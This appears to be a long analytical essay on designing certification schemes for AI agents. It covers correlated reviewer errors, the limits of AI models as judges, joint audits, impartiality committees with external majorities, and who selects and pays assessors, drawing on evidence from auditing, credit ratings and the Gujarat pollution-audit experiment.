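Suppose each reviewer misses a particular defect with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. At r = 0, one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's. At r = 1, they always miss the same defects. The chance that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss the defect if they err independently, and the second is the extra risk from shared blind spots. If p is 20 per cent, both miss the defect 4 per cent of the time at r = 0, 12 per cent at r = 0.5 and 20 per cent at r = 1. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula for auditors of AI agents.

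Reviewers also fail products that should pass. Suppose 100 companies apply, 20 of them with a faulty agent, and each reviewer wrongly fails 5 per cent of the sound agents. In the table, wrongful failures are assumed to be as correlated between reviewers as misses are.

| Rule | Faulty agents certified, of 20 | Sound agents refused, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Two reviewers, either can fail a client, r = 0 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
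| Two reviewers, either can fail a client, r = 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Two reviewers, either can fail a client, r = 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to fail a client, r = 0.5 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

Requiring both reviewers to sign a refusal certifies more faulty agents than using a single reviewer would. A scheme that advertises a two-signature requirement should therefore specify whether it applies to passes or refusals.

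Wrongful failures also add up across criteria. If a client has to meet 50 criteria and a reviewer has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing each one, a fully compliant client has a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful failure. With two independent reviewers who can each fail a criterion, the chance rises to 63 per cent. This is a good reason for reviewers to discuss a disagreement instead of letting it automatically fail the client.

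### What agreement between reviewers measures

Two assessors grade Larkfield on 100 criteria. They agree that it meets 70 and fails 15. They disagree on the other 15, of which assessor A passes 8 and assessor B passes 7.

They agree on 85 per cent of the criteria, but two people who mostly hand out passes would often agree by luck. A passes 78 criteria and B passes 77. Grading at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.78 × 0.77 + 0.22 × 0.23, or about 65 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the assessors got from luck towards perfect agreement:

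(0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57.

That is a middling result. The scheme should next read the 15 disagreements. If most of them concern two or three criteria, the wording of those criteria probably needs work.

Kappa is easy to misread when nearly everyone passes. If the assessors had jointly passed 84 criteria and jointly failed one, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still agree on 85 per cent of the criteria, but kappa would drop to about 0.04. A pilot with only well-prepared clients could therefore produce a very low kappa even with ordinary assessors.

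Kappa also doesn't show whether the assessors are right. A kappa of 1 could come from two excellent assessors or from two who share every mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) advises against using kappa to measure shared errors, because its value also depends on how common each grade is. Measuring r directly requires cases with known answers, such as agents with planted faults.

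Even without known answers, the overlap gives a rough minimum for how many faults both assessors missed. A alone found 7 faults, B alone found 8, and both found another 15. If all these findings were correct and the assessors worked independently, both missed about 7 × 8 ÷ 15, or nearly 4, more. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) applies this method to AI reviewers at a hypothetical conference and treats the estimate as a lower bound when reviewers tend to spot the same things. Its other method is to have experts examine a sample of the items that no reviewer picked. A certification scheme could likewise send a third assessor some of the items that both assessors passed.

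### Joint audits in France and Denmark

Financial auditing has the longest experience with compulsory second assessors. In a joint audit, two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report. This is a hybrid of the two procedures, since each firm checks the other's work but mostly doesn't repeat it.

France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966, and Denmark required them until 2005. Large audit networks tried to get round the rule in both countries in the 1980s, according to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*. H2A, the French audit regulator, reports in *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* that France barred joint auditors from belonging to the same firm in 1993, and in 2007 required a balanced split of the work and a documented review of the other firm's part. H2A also reports that Denmark recommended in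 1995 that both auditors take part in every phase, but set no minimum share of the work for each.

When Denmark required listed companies to have two auditors, one firm sometimes did the whole audit while the other, known as a "lunch auditor", went to a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. Such cases were apparently not widespread. In the year the requirement ended, 68 per cent of listed Danish companies had a single auditor, and by 2019, 98 per cent did. Clients clearly didn't think the second auditor was worth the fee, although some might also have been glad to lose an auditor who asked awkward questions.

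That fee can be substantial. Researchers report in The CFO's *Joint audits* that French companies with one of the four biggest audit firms paid about 25 per cent more than British companies audited by one of the four, and about 55 per cent more than Italian ones. French companies with two of the four paid about 40 per cent more than the British companies and 80 per cent more than the Italian ones. *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), found a smaller gap with Britain, of 10 to 28 per cent for all but the largest companies.

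Researchers still disagree about whether the extra money buys better audits. Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, studied a large sample of European companies and found that the higher French fees went with lower audit risk. They also measured quality by auditors' readiness to warn that a company might not survive, and again concluded that joint audits improve it. In Danish data for 2002 to 2010, joint audits cost more but were not associated with a significant difference in the quality of reported earnings. IFAC reviewed earlier research and judged the evidence unclear, with some studies finding better audits and others finding no effect or harm. France differs from its neighbours in many ways besides its audit rules, so cross-border comparisons cannot settle the question.

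Denmark's experience suggests how a second assessor becomes useless. Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, found that companies switching to one auditor saved money in the short term only if one of their two auditors had been dominant. Perhaps the dominant firm could take over easily because it was already doing most of the work. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm that favours joint audits, quotes a 2021 theoretical analysis by Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani, in which an auditor is most likely to free-ride on the other's work when the two differ in expertise. An AI scheme that pairs a specialist with a generalist has this problem from the start, so it should specify which criteria each must grade without the other's help.

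### When a second person makes things worse

Having two people review each assessment may encourage corruption as well as laziness. The four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision, is a standard precaution against corruption. Schickora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) tested it in a laboratory bribery game and found that pairs made more corrupt decisions than individuals did. In the players' messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for others.

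In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had pairs of people roll dice in private and paid them if they reported the same number. Honest pairs would match about 17 per cent of the time, but these pairs reported a match 81.5 per cent of the time. Pairs cheated less when one player's pay did not depend on the match. Games for small sums are very different from certification, where people have careers to lose. Still, it would be sensible to ensure that at least one reviewer gains nothing from a pass.

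Studies of honest error are more favourable to double review, at least where the second person works blind. In 2011, Ulery and colleagues tested 169 American fingerprint examiners, who wrongly ruled out 7.5 per cent of true matches and declared a match in 0.1 per cent of the cases where there was none. Separate examination by another participant would have caught every false match and most of the wrong exclusions. Verification can fail badly when the second person knows the first person's conclusion, as it did in 2004, when FBI examiners wrongly confirmed a colleague's match between a print from the Madrid train bombings and Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack.

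In breast screening, the number of women called back for further tests depends on how two readers settle disagreements. A 2001 review by Dinnes and colleagues found that a second reader detected 3 to 11 more cancers for every 10,000 women. More women had to come back if either reader could recall them, but fewer did if the readers reached a consensus or went to arbitration. The increase under the either-reader rule fits the table, where letting either reviewer fail a client raised the number of wrongful refusals.

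A scheme may not need two reviewers for every criterion. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women (Lång et al., 2023), software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and the riskiest went to two. Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading than under ordinary double reading, and detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading. The software's marks may have contributed more to the extra detections than the allocation of radiologists did. Even so, an AI scheme could reasonably give every client one reviewer and add a second for the criteria where a wrong pass would do most harm.

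Difficult cases limit how much any pair of reviewers can catch. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose in mammograms are also hard for AI. So r can be well above zero even when the reviewers have almost nothing in common.

### AI models as reviewers

A scheme that can't find another qualified person might use an AI model as the second reviewer, or several models as a panel. But models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

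Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation and an 8 per cent error rate, the formula implies that two such models are both wrong in 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for independent reviewers.

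Adding models helps less and less. With n reviewers and an average error correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers. Kohli found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators on the same tasks are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people's errors are correlated too, but less strongly. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

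Using a second model from another supplier may not make errors less correlated. The *SynthAVE* models' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers as between those from the same provider. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models made many more mistakes and were right only about two-thirds of the time.

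How a scheme combines the reviews may matter more than which models it uses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers inserted errors into papers and counted an error as found if any model caught it. Together the models found 83.3 per cent of the errors, compared with 71.6 per cent for the best single model. This suggests that AI reviewers in a certification scheme should each add suspected faults to a list for a person to check, and should not vote on the certificate. The person will have to sort through more false alarms.

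Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being more capable rather than from using two different models.

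### Two reviewers with the same employer

Suppose Northgate keeps both its roles and has two of its own staff review each assessment in parallel. They would catch more mistakes, and an assessor who wanted to favour a friend would need the other reviewer's help. But Northgate would still have a conflict of interest from writing the criteria and grading against them. Both reviewers' salaries would come from the income that grows by $600,000 if more clients pass. If Northgate lowered the pass mark, two scrupulous reviewers would both apply the lower mark and agree with each other.

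They would also share the drafters' blind spots, because both would have learned what the refund criterion means from the colleagues who wrote it. If an agent gave out unlimited store credit, both would look up the criterion, find nothing about store credit and pass the agent. For that defect r is 1, and ten more reviewers from the same office wouldn't change the result. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written separately to one specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence from 0 to 3, a second team in the same reporting line scores only 1.

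Northgate could improve on this without giving up either role. ANAB allows the reviewer to work for another organisation, so Northgate could hire an outsider who has only the published criteria, earns the same fee whatever the result, and can file a dissent that Northgate may not delete. Someone who had never heard what the drafters meant by "refund" would be much more likely to ask about store credit. But Northgate could still rewrite the criterion afterwards and choose a different reviewer next year.

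## Setting up an impartiality committee with an external majority

A second reviewer sees one client's file at a time, so they wouldn't notice if Northgate had loosened its pass mark just before a dozen clients were due to fail, or had stopped hiring reviewers who dissented. An impartiality committee oversees the whole certification body, so it has a better chance of noticing. An external majority means that most of the committee's members come from outside that body. None of the early AI schemes appears to have published a rule requiring one, so a designer has to borrow from the general standards for certification and from finance.

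### What the standards require

For product certification, ISO/IEC 17065 requires a "mechanism" for safeguarding impartiality, which can be a committee. According to the *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an accreditation body, the mechanism gives input on the certification body's impartiality policies, on any tendency to let commercial considerations interfere with impartiality, and on anything else that affects confidence in its certificates. A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives an extra fee for a faster decision as an example of a commercial consideration. The committee could review how the certification body handles such cases and conclude that the arrangement does not protect impartiality.

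No single interest may predominate in the mechanism, and everyone who works for the certification body, including outside contractors, counts as one interest. Northgate therefore could not present one of its freelance assessors as an independent member. Northgate must also identify the parties with a significant interest and invite them. According to European Accreditation's *Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality* (2022), a one-person committee is very unlikely to satisfy these rules, even if that person has authority to speak for several groups.

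Committee members must have access to all the information they need. If top management does not follow their input, they may act independently, for instance by informing the accreditation body, as long as they respect confidentiality. However, management should not follow input that conflicts with the certification body's operating procedures, and this exception is wide because Northgate writes those procedures. Management should also record its reasons for rejecting the input, but A2LA points out that "should" makes this only a recommendation.

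The rules for certifying management systems are less strict than they used to be. The first edition of ISO/IEC 17021 required certification bodies to set up a committee, on which clients, their customers, regulators and consumer associations could sit (ISO, 2006). The second edition, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (ISO, 2011), kept the committee and required the certification body to show it how it dealt with conflicts of interest. The 2015 edition, ISO/IEC 17021-1, replaced the committee with a duty to consult interested parties. The clause, as reproduced by NABCB, requires balanced consultation and lists a committee as only one way of doing it. It gives the people consulted no right to see files or bypass management.

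The AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006 (*Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, 2025), applies the 2015 rules on impartiality and adds bans on consulting and internal audits, but it does not restore the requirement for an impartiality committee. A certification body can therefore be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 work without one, so a scheme owner who wants a committee has to require it.

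The standards also don't require committee members to understand the work, so a committee that oversees the testing of AI agents could consist entirely of people who have never read a test log. Accreditation bodies once had to verify that a certification body had set competence criteria for its committee members. European Accreditation's *Competence criteria and evaluation for members of committee for safeguarding impartiality* (2025) confirms that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires no such criteria unless members take part in the certification process, and takes the same approach to ISO/IEC 17065.

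### Balance and an external majority

Requiring an external majority limits the certification body's own staff more strictly than requiring balance does. A2LA suggests that a body that can't recruit an even mix of members could weight their votes. In its example, the impartiality mechanism consists of two staff members and one representative of the scheme owner, and each staff member's input counts half as much as the owner's. This arrangement is balanced, but two of the three members work for the certification body, so an external majority would require at least two more outsiders. The same arrangement wouldn't even be balanced at Northgate, because Northgate is also the scheme owner and all three members would be insiders.

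A majority rule alone, though, would let Northgate fill every outside seat with clients. A scheme needs both rules, and a narrow definition of "outside". SAC, Singapore's accreditation body, requires an auditing organisation formed by an association to have an impartiality committee and demonstrate that it is independent of the association's members. An AI scheme run by a trade group should similarly treat the group's member companies as insiders.

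Former employees are a harder case because they often understand the work best. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises two years as a sufficient gap between advising a client and auditing it. Two years also seems a reasonable minimum between leaving Northgate and joining its impartiality committee.

### Seven members on paper and in the meeting

Suppose Northgate's committee has seven members. Three are on its staff. The other four are a manager at Larkfield, a manager at another client, a consumer advocate and a university researcher. Northgate can truthfully report an external majority of four to three, but only the advocate and the researcher are independent of both Northgate and its clients. If Northgate proposed a looser pass mark, the staff and the client managers might all welcome it and win by five votes to two. (A client far above the mark might prefer to keep it high and its rivals out, which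 isn't independence either.)

Absences may also remove the external majority. With a quorum of four, a meeting could go ahead with three staff and one outsider, who might be Larkfield's manager. Suppose that staff always attend, because they work in the building, and that each outsider independently attends three meetings in four. All four outsiders would then be present at 0.75⁴, or 32 per cent, of meetings, and only at those meetings would they outnumber the staff. At another 42 per cent, each side would have three votes. If the chair were a member of staff with a casting vote, staff could win votes at about two-thirds of meetings.

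The table compares this with two alternatives, using the same attendance rates.

| Who votes | Quorum | Outsiders ahead | Tied | Staff ahead | No quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three staff, four outsiders | Four | 32% | 42% | 26% | Under 1% |
| Two staff, five outsiders | Four | 90% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| One member of staff, four outsiders | Three | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Under the last arrangement, the same seven people could meet, with two of Northgate's three staff answering questions but not voting. European Accreditation's *Question 44.6 ISO/IEC 17065* (2022) allows a certification body's staff to vote as a single interest, while others, including top managers, attend as observers.

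Northgate's one vote and the two client votes would still defeat the advocate and the researcher. Replacing one client manager with a shop owner who buys refund agents and has no stake in Northgate or the companies it certifies would give the independent members three of the five votes. One of those three should chair the committee and hold the casting vote, so that they can still win a vote if one of them is ill.

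A higher quorum alone doesn't prevent staff from outvoting outsiders. Some accounting firms have a public interest committee, which brings outsiders into the firm's oversight. Under MHA's *Public Interest Committee* terms, the quorum is two-thirds of the members. For Northgate's original seven members, that would mean five, and three staff could still outvote two outsiders. If the chair is absent, MHA's remaining members elect one of themselves to chair the meeting. Under that rule, Northgate's staff could elect a colleague. A scheme should count outsiders separately for the quorum and name an independent deputy chair in advance.

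### Appointment, terms and pay

Northgate's managers could undo all of this by choosing friendly outsiders and dropping awkward ones. According to BRE Global's *Impartiality*, a page from a British certification body, prospective members are proposed to the body and are usually professors and experts from industry or academia. Such people probably understand the tests well, but those who rely on a certificate have more to lose if it is granted too easily. In an AI scheme, outside organisations such as a consumer association and a retailers' group could each choose a member. Northgate could object to a nominee only for a conflict of interest.

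The EU's rules for credit rating agencies, published by its securities markets regulator, ESMA, protect independent board members much better than the certification standards protect committee members. These agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. At least a third of an agency's administrative or supervisory board, and no fewer than two people, must be independent members who take no part in the ratings. Each serves one fixed term of up to five years. The agency may not link their pay to its business performance and may dismiss them only for misconduct or professional underperformance.

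The EU test requires only a third of members to be independent, well short of a majority. Northgate's original seven-member committee would still fail if client managers didn't count as independent, because it would need three independent members and has only two. The protections for members matter more than the fraction, though. Members limited to one term have no reason to please managers in order to be reappointed, and members whom managers can dismiss only for cause can disagree with them without losing their seats. Few people are suited to serve on an AI scheme's committee, so the scheme should stagger their terms to avoid losing everyone's experience at once.

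The EU also requires most board members, including the independent ones, to have sufficient expertise in financial services. If an agency rates structured finance (securities built from pools of loans and other assets), at least one independent member must have senior-level experience in those markets. An AI scheme could similarly reserve a seat for an outsider who has tested AI systems professionally, because Northgate's staff could otherwise easily win every technical argument.

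Leaving members unpaid would favour client companies, which can send a manager on full salary, while a small consumer group can't spare anyone. If Northgate paid four outsiders $1,000 a day for six days a year, it would spend $24,000. For another $20,000, the committee could have four files regraded at $5,000 each. Spread over 60 certificates, the $44,000 total comes to about $730 per certificate, against a fee of $30,000. The scheme should fix that budget in advance so that Northgate can't cut it after an unwelcome report.

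### How rating committees behave

Committees may not follow good written rules when their members are busy and the agenda is full. The *Credit Rating Agencies multi-firm review* (2025) by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined the committees that decide credit ratings, using firms' documents, interviews with management, and observation of live and mock meetings. These committees consist of analysts, so they resemble a certification body's decision-makers more than an impartiality committee, but members of either group would recognize the problems.

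Most firms had systems for identifying eligible members, yet ineligible staff took part in some committees, against the firms' own policies. The FCA heard of chairs who had discussed a rating with the issuer, the borrower under assessment, before the meeting. Remote attendees challenged less than those in the room. Some chairs asked members whether they had been given enough time to read the papers, which generally went out at least 24 hours ahead. The FCA also told firms to justify any meeting held without a quorum. It gave no counts, so readers can't tell how common each failing was.

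The finding about remote attendance is a concern for a committee that depends on outsiders, because they are the members most likely to attend remotely. Northgate could hold at least half of its meetings in person, or have everyone join remotely when anyone does. It should also copy a practice the FCA praised, in which members vote in reverse order of seniority so that junior members don't just follow senior ones. On Northgate's committee, the outsiders would speak and vote before the staff.

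### Powers over certificates and criteria

Giving the committee a veto over certificates would probably weaken it. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certification body must keep the authority to appoint and withdraw members of any committee involved in the certification process, so Northgate could then dismiss members who blocked its certificates. Members would also have to judge, at the end of the year, whether decisions they had shared in were impartial.

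Giving outside members the power to demand a fresh review avoids most of this. If two of them doubted that Larkfield deserved its certificate, they could send the file to a reviewer of their choice, and Northgate would have to read the result before confirming or withdrawing the certificate. Northgate would still make the decision and be responsible for it.

The committee needs a veto over any loosening of the criteria. Lowering the pass mark affects every client at once and brings Northgate an extra $600,000 a year, whereas a single doubtful certificate is worth $30,000. ISO/IEC 17065's clause on responsibility for the criteria does not prevent Northgate from making some changes conditional on the committee's consent. BRE Global's committee already reviews proposals for new or revised standards and schemes, although a review is much weaker than a veto. Northgate should still be able to tighten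 a criterion quickly when its testers find a gap, with the committee checking afterwards that the change did not simply shut out newcomers.

The committee should also be able to raise concerns outside the company. BRE Global's *Terms of reference* let the committee take a serious problem to the parent group's risk and audit committee and, where appropriate, ultimately inform the accreditation bodies independently. This gives the company a fair chance to fix the problem, but it could be slow. Northgate's rules could give management 30 days to answer, after which the committee may write to the accreditation body.

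Outside members should not need a majority vote to report a concern. ISO/IEC 17065 gives the right of independent action to the committee as a whole, so three staff could vote down such action at a badly attended meeting. Under the EU's rules for credit rating agencies, by contrast, the independent board members give their own opinions on the agency's methods, quality control and handling of conflicts, and ESMA can ask to see them. An AI scheme could let any two outside members report a concern or publish a dissent with clients' names and secrets removed.

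### Evidence from company boards

Research on company boards is the closest large body of evidence, but much of it measures financial performance rather than impartiality. *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) pooled 159 samples and found little evidence linking a board's composition to better financial results. More recently, *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions* reported that neither original studies nor meta-analyses had found a substantial link between independent boards and company performance. It argues that the relation depends on a country's institutions.

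An impartiality committee can do its job and still reduce profits, as Northgate's would if it blocked the looser pass mark. Studies of misconduct are therefore more relevant than studies of profit. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 American companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 that had not. The companies without fraud had a significantly higher share of outsiders on their boards, but merely having an audit committee made no significant difference.

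Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, comes nearest to testing an external majority. Klein used nearly 700 yearly observations of large American companies to measure abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's business doesn't explain and that may indicate manipulated profits. These were smaller where the board or the audit committee was more independent. The effects were most pronounced where outsiders were in the minority, which suggests that reaching a majority matters more than increasing a majority to full membership. However, companies with nothing to hide may be more willing to appoint outsiders, and neither Beasley nor Klein could assign boards at random to rule that out.

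Committee members can also be less independent than their formal status suggests. *A Survey of Recent Evidence on Boards of Directors and CEO Incentives* reports benefits from having large proportions of independent directors on audit, pay and nominating committees. It also describes studies that found serious flaws in the usual definitions of independence, and others that found independent directors were less effective when they had social ties to the chief executive or too many other commitments. A professor who has no contract with Northgate but has socialized with its founder for twenty years would meet most written definitions of independence.

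None of these studies measures impartiality committees in certification. A comparison should be possible, because certification bodies for management systems have been free since 2015 to keep their committees or consult in some other way. An accreditation body could repeat a random sample of audits from both groups and see which group's certificates were confirmed more often. Bodies that chose to keep a committee may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison would be much stronger if it also included results from before 2015.

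### Dependence on insiders

The committee's external members know only what the certification body shows them. According to the *Statement of Impartiality* (2019) of the German certification body TÜV Saar, top management regularly gives the steering committee insight into its risk analyses. That is useful, but the managers have already decided what counts as a risk. BRE Global gives its committee a wider view, including the results of internal and external audits, complaints, appeals, and suspended or withdrawn certificates. But a lenient pass rarely produces any of these, because Larkfield won't appeal against a certificate it didn't deserve and a shopper who never received a forbidden refund has no reason to complain.

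The remedy is to let the committee choose what it reviews. It could draw its four files at random from the passes and tell Northgate which ones only when it needs them. It could also see every proposed change to the criteria, with a count of the clients who would newly pass or fail. Complaints from assessors should go directly to the chair. The right of access in ISO/IEC 17065 supports all of this, but members will have to use it, and that takes more than two meetings a year.

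### Lending respectability

A committee may also do nothing except make the certification body look good. Simply Certification, a British certification body, has a web page where members of its impartiality committee praise it. One calls it "one of the leading certification services in the UK". They may well be sincere, but a buyer who reads this can hardly treat them as sceptical overseers. A committee's aims can create the same problem. Under Mazars' *UK PIC Terms of Reference*, the accounting firm's public interest committee has an external majority, with at least three independent members and two insiders, but one of its tasks is to help the firm secure its reputation, including in its non-audit businesses.

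The best answer to this objection is for the committee to publish what it did rather than its opinion of its host. An annual report could state how many files the members opened, what changes they asked Northgate to make, and which of these Northgate refused and why. A scheme should require written reasons for refusals, since ISO/IEC 17065 only recommends them. It should also ban advertising that names or quotes members. If a committee reports no disagreement for three years, somebody should check whether the body it oversees really is exemplary.

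An accreditation body could sit in on the impartiality committee's meetings. In European Accreditation's *EA/CC FAQs* (2014), its certification committee agreed that accreditation bodies may decide for themselves whether to witness such meetings. That answer dates from when impartiality committees were compulsory for management systems certification. An AI scheme could give accreditation bodies the same right in its rules.

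Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) take a more radical view in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. They argue that internal auditing of AI easily becomes safety-washing, a show of concern that leaves the risks in place, and that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility. They propose a separate board to set and keep revising standards for AI audits, with continuing input from the people affected. The board would have its own mandate, so no certification body could dismiss its members or ignore its advice.

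Northgate could set up a committee within a few weeks, whereas a new standards board needs money, staff and probably a law. The committee's record could also show when a separate board has become necessary. For example, Northgate could adopt a rule that if management overrules the outside members on a change to the criteria twice within a year, Northgate must hand the criteria to a separate body.

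## Deciding who selects and pays the assessor

If Northgate hands its criteria to a separate body and keeps only the assessments, it still has a reason to be lenient, because Larkfield picks its assessor, pays the fee and can go elsewhere next year. At $20,000 an assessment, Northgate earns $2 million from 100 applicants, however many pass. If it refuses 40 of them and half of those leave for another assessor, it loses $400,000 a year. Fees for second attempts might make up the loss at first, but a client that leaves may never return. Passing 20 applicants it should have refused would reduce the loss by $200,000. The combined body stood to gain $600,000 from a looser threshold, so separation reduces the incentive to be lenient but doesn't remove it.

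### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. Most of these plants choose and pay a private firm to measure pollutants in their waste water and chimney gases and report the results to the state regulator.

Public authorities set the pollution limits, so auditors had no say in the criteria. The rules also included familiar safeguards: audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

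Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
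2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

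Near the end, the researchers also back-checked plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, with 73 per cent of the readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent.

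Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. That makes it hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest firms. It also means that the people running a scheme can't expect to solve the problem just by approving better assessors.

Pollution at the treated plants fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The way the regulator applied penalties probably explains this. The regulator seldom threatened to close plants slightly over a limit or cut off their electricity, but it took one of these steps in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where a bad report was likely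 to lead to a penalty. Similarly, if being refused certification has no effect on an AI product's sales or its maker's liability, a scheme could have perfectly honest assessors without improving the products.

Nobody can say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treated plant got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up numbers. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them work. Even a randomly assigned auditor would have a strong reason to skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost.

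The Gujarat results give some hints about the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began. At untreated plants, audit firms became more accurate soon after a back-check on one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so the results do not prove that a scheme copying only the random assignment would work.

For a criterion like Larkfield's refund limit, back-checks should work at least as well as they did in Gujarat, because a second laboratory can run the same saved version of the agent against the same customers, whereas chimney gas changes from day to day. An accuracy bonus is riskier for a criterion such as "does not manipulate customers", on which honest assessors disagree, because it would reward an assessor for guessing what the back-checker will conclude.

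Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might weaken after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. Even during the experiment, 39 per cent of particle readings at treated plants fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

### Who pays for credit ratings

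Credit rating agencies once charged investors for ratings, but later charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines Standard & Poor's (S&P), which began charging issuers in 1974. Moody's already did so, which made its rating of the same bond a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level after issuers began paying. They rose only for bonds on which S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it expected higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

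Higher ratings from agencies paid by issuers can reflect greater accuracy as well as leniency. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies that adopted issuer payment became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Perhaps issuers share more information with an agency they have hired. If the pass rate in an AI certification scheme rose after a change in who pays, it would be similarly unclear whether assessors had become more lenient. Only back-checks, or a record of what certified agents went on to do, could settle the question.

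Other research does suggest that rating agencies are more lenient when issuers pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged risky mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank denied the top rating by one agency would go to another. S&P and Moody's later settled with the American government over inflated ratings of these securities, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). The agencies may have known enough to give better ratings. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately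 than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

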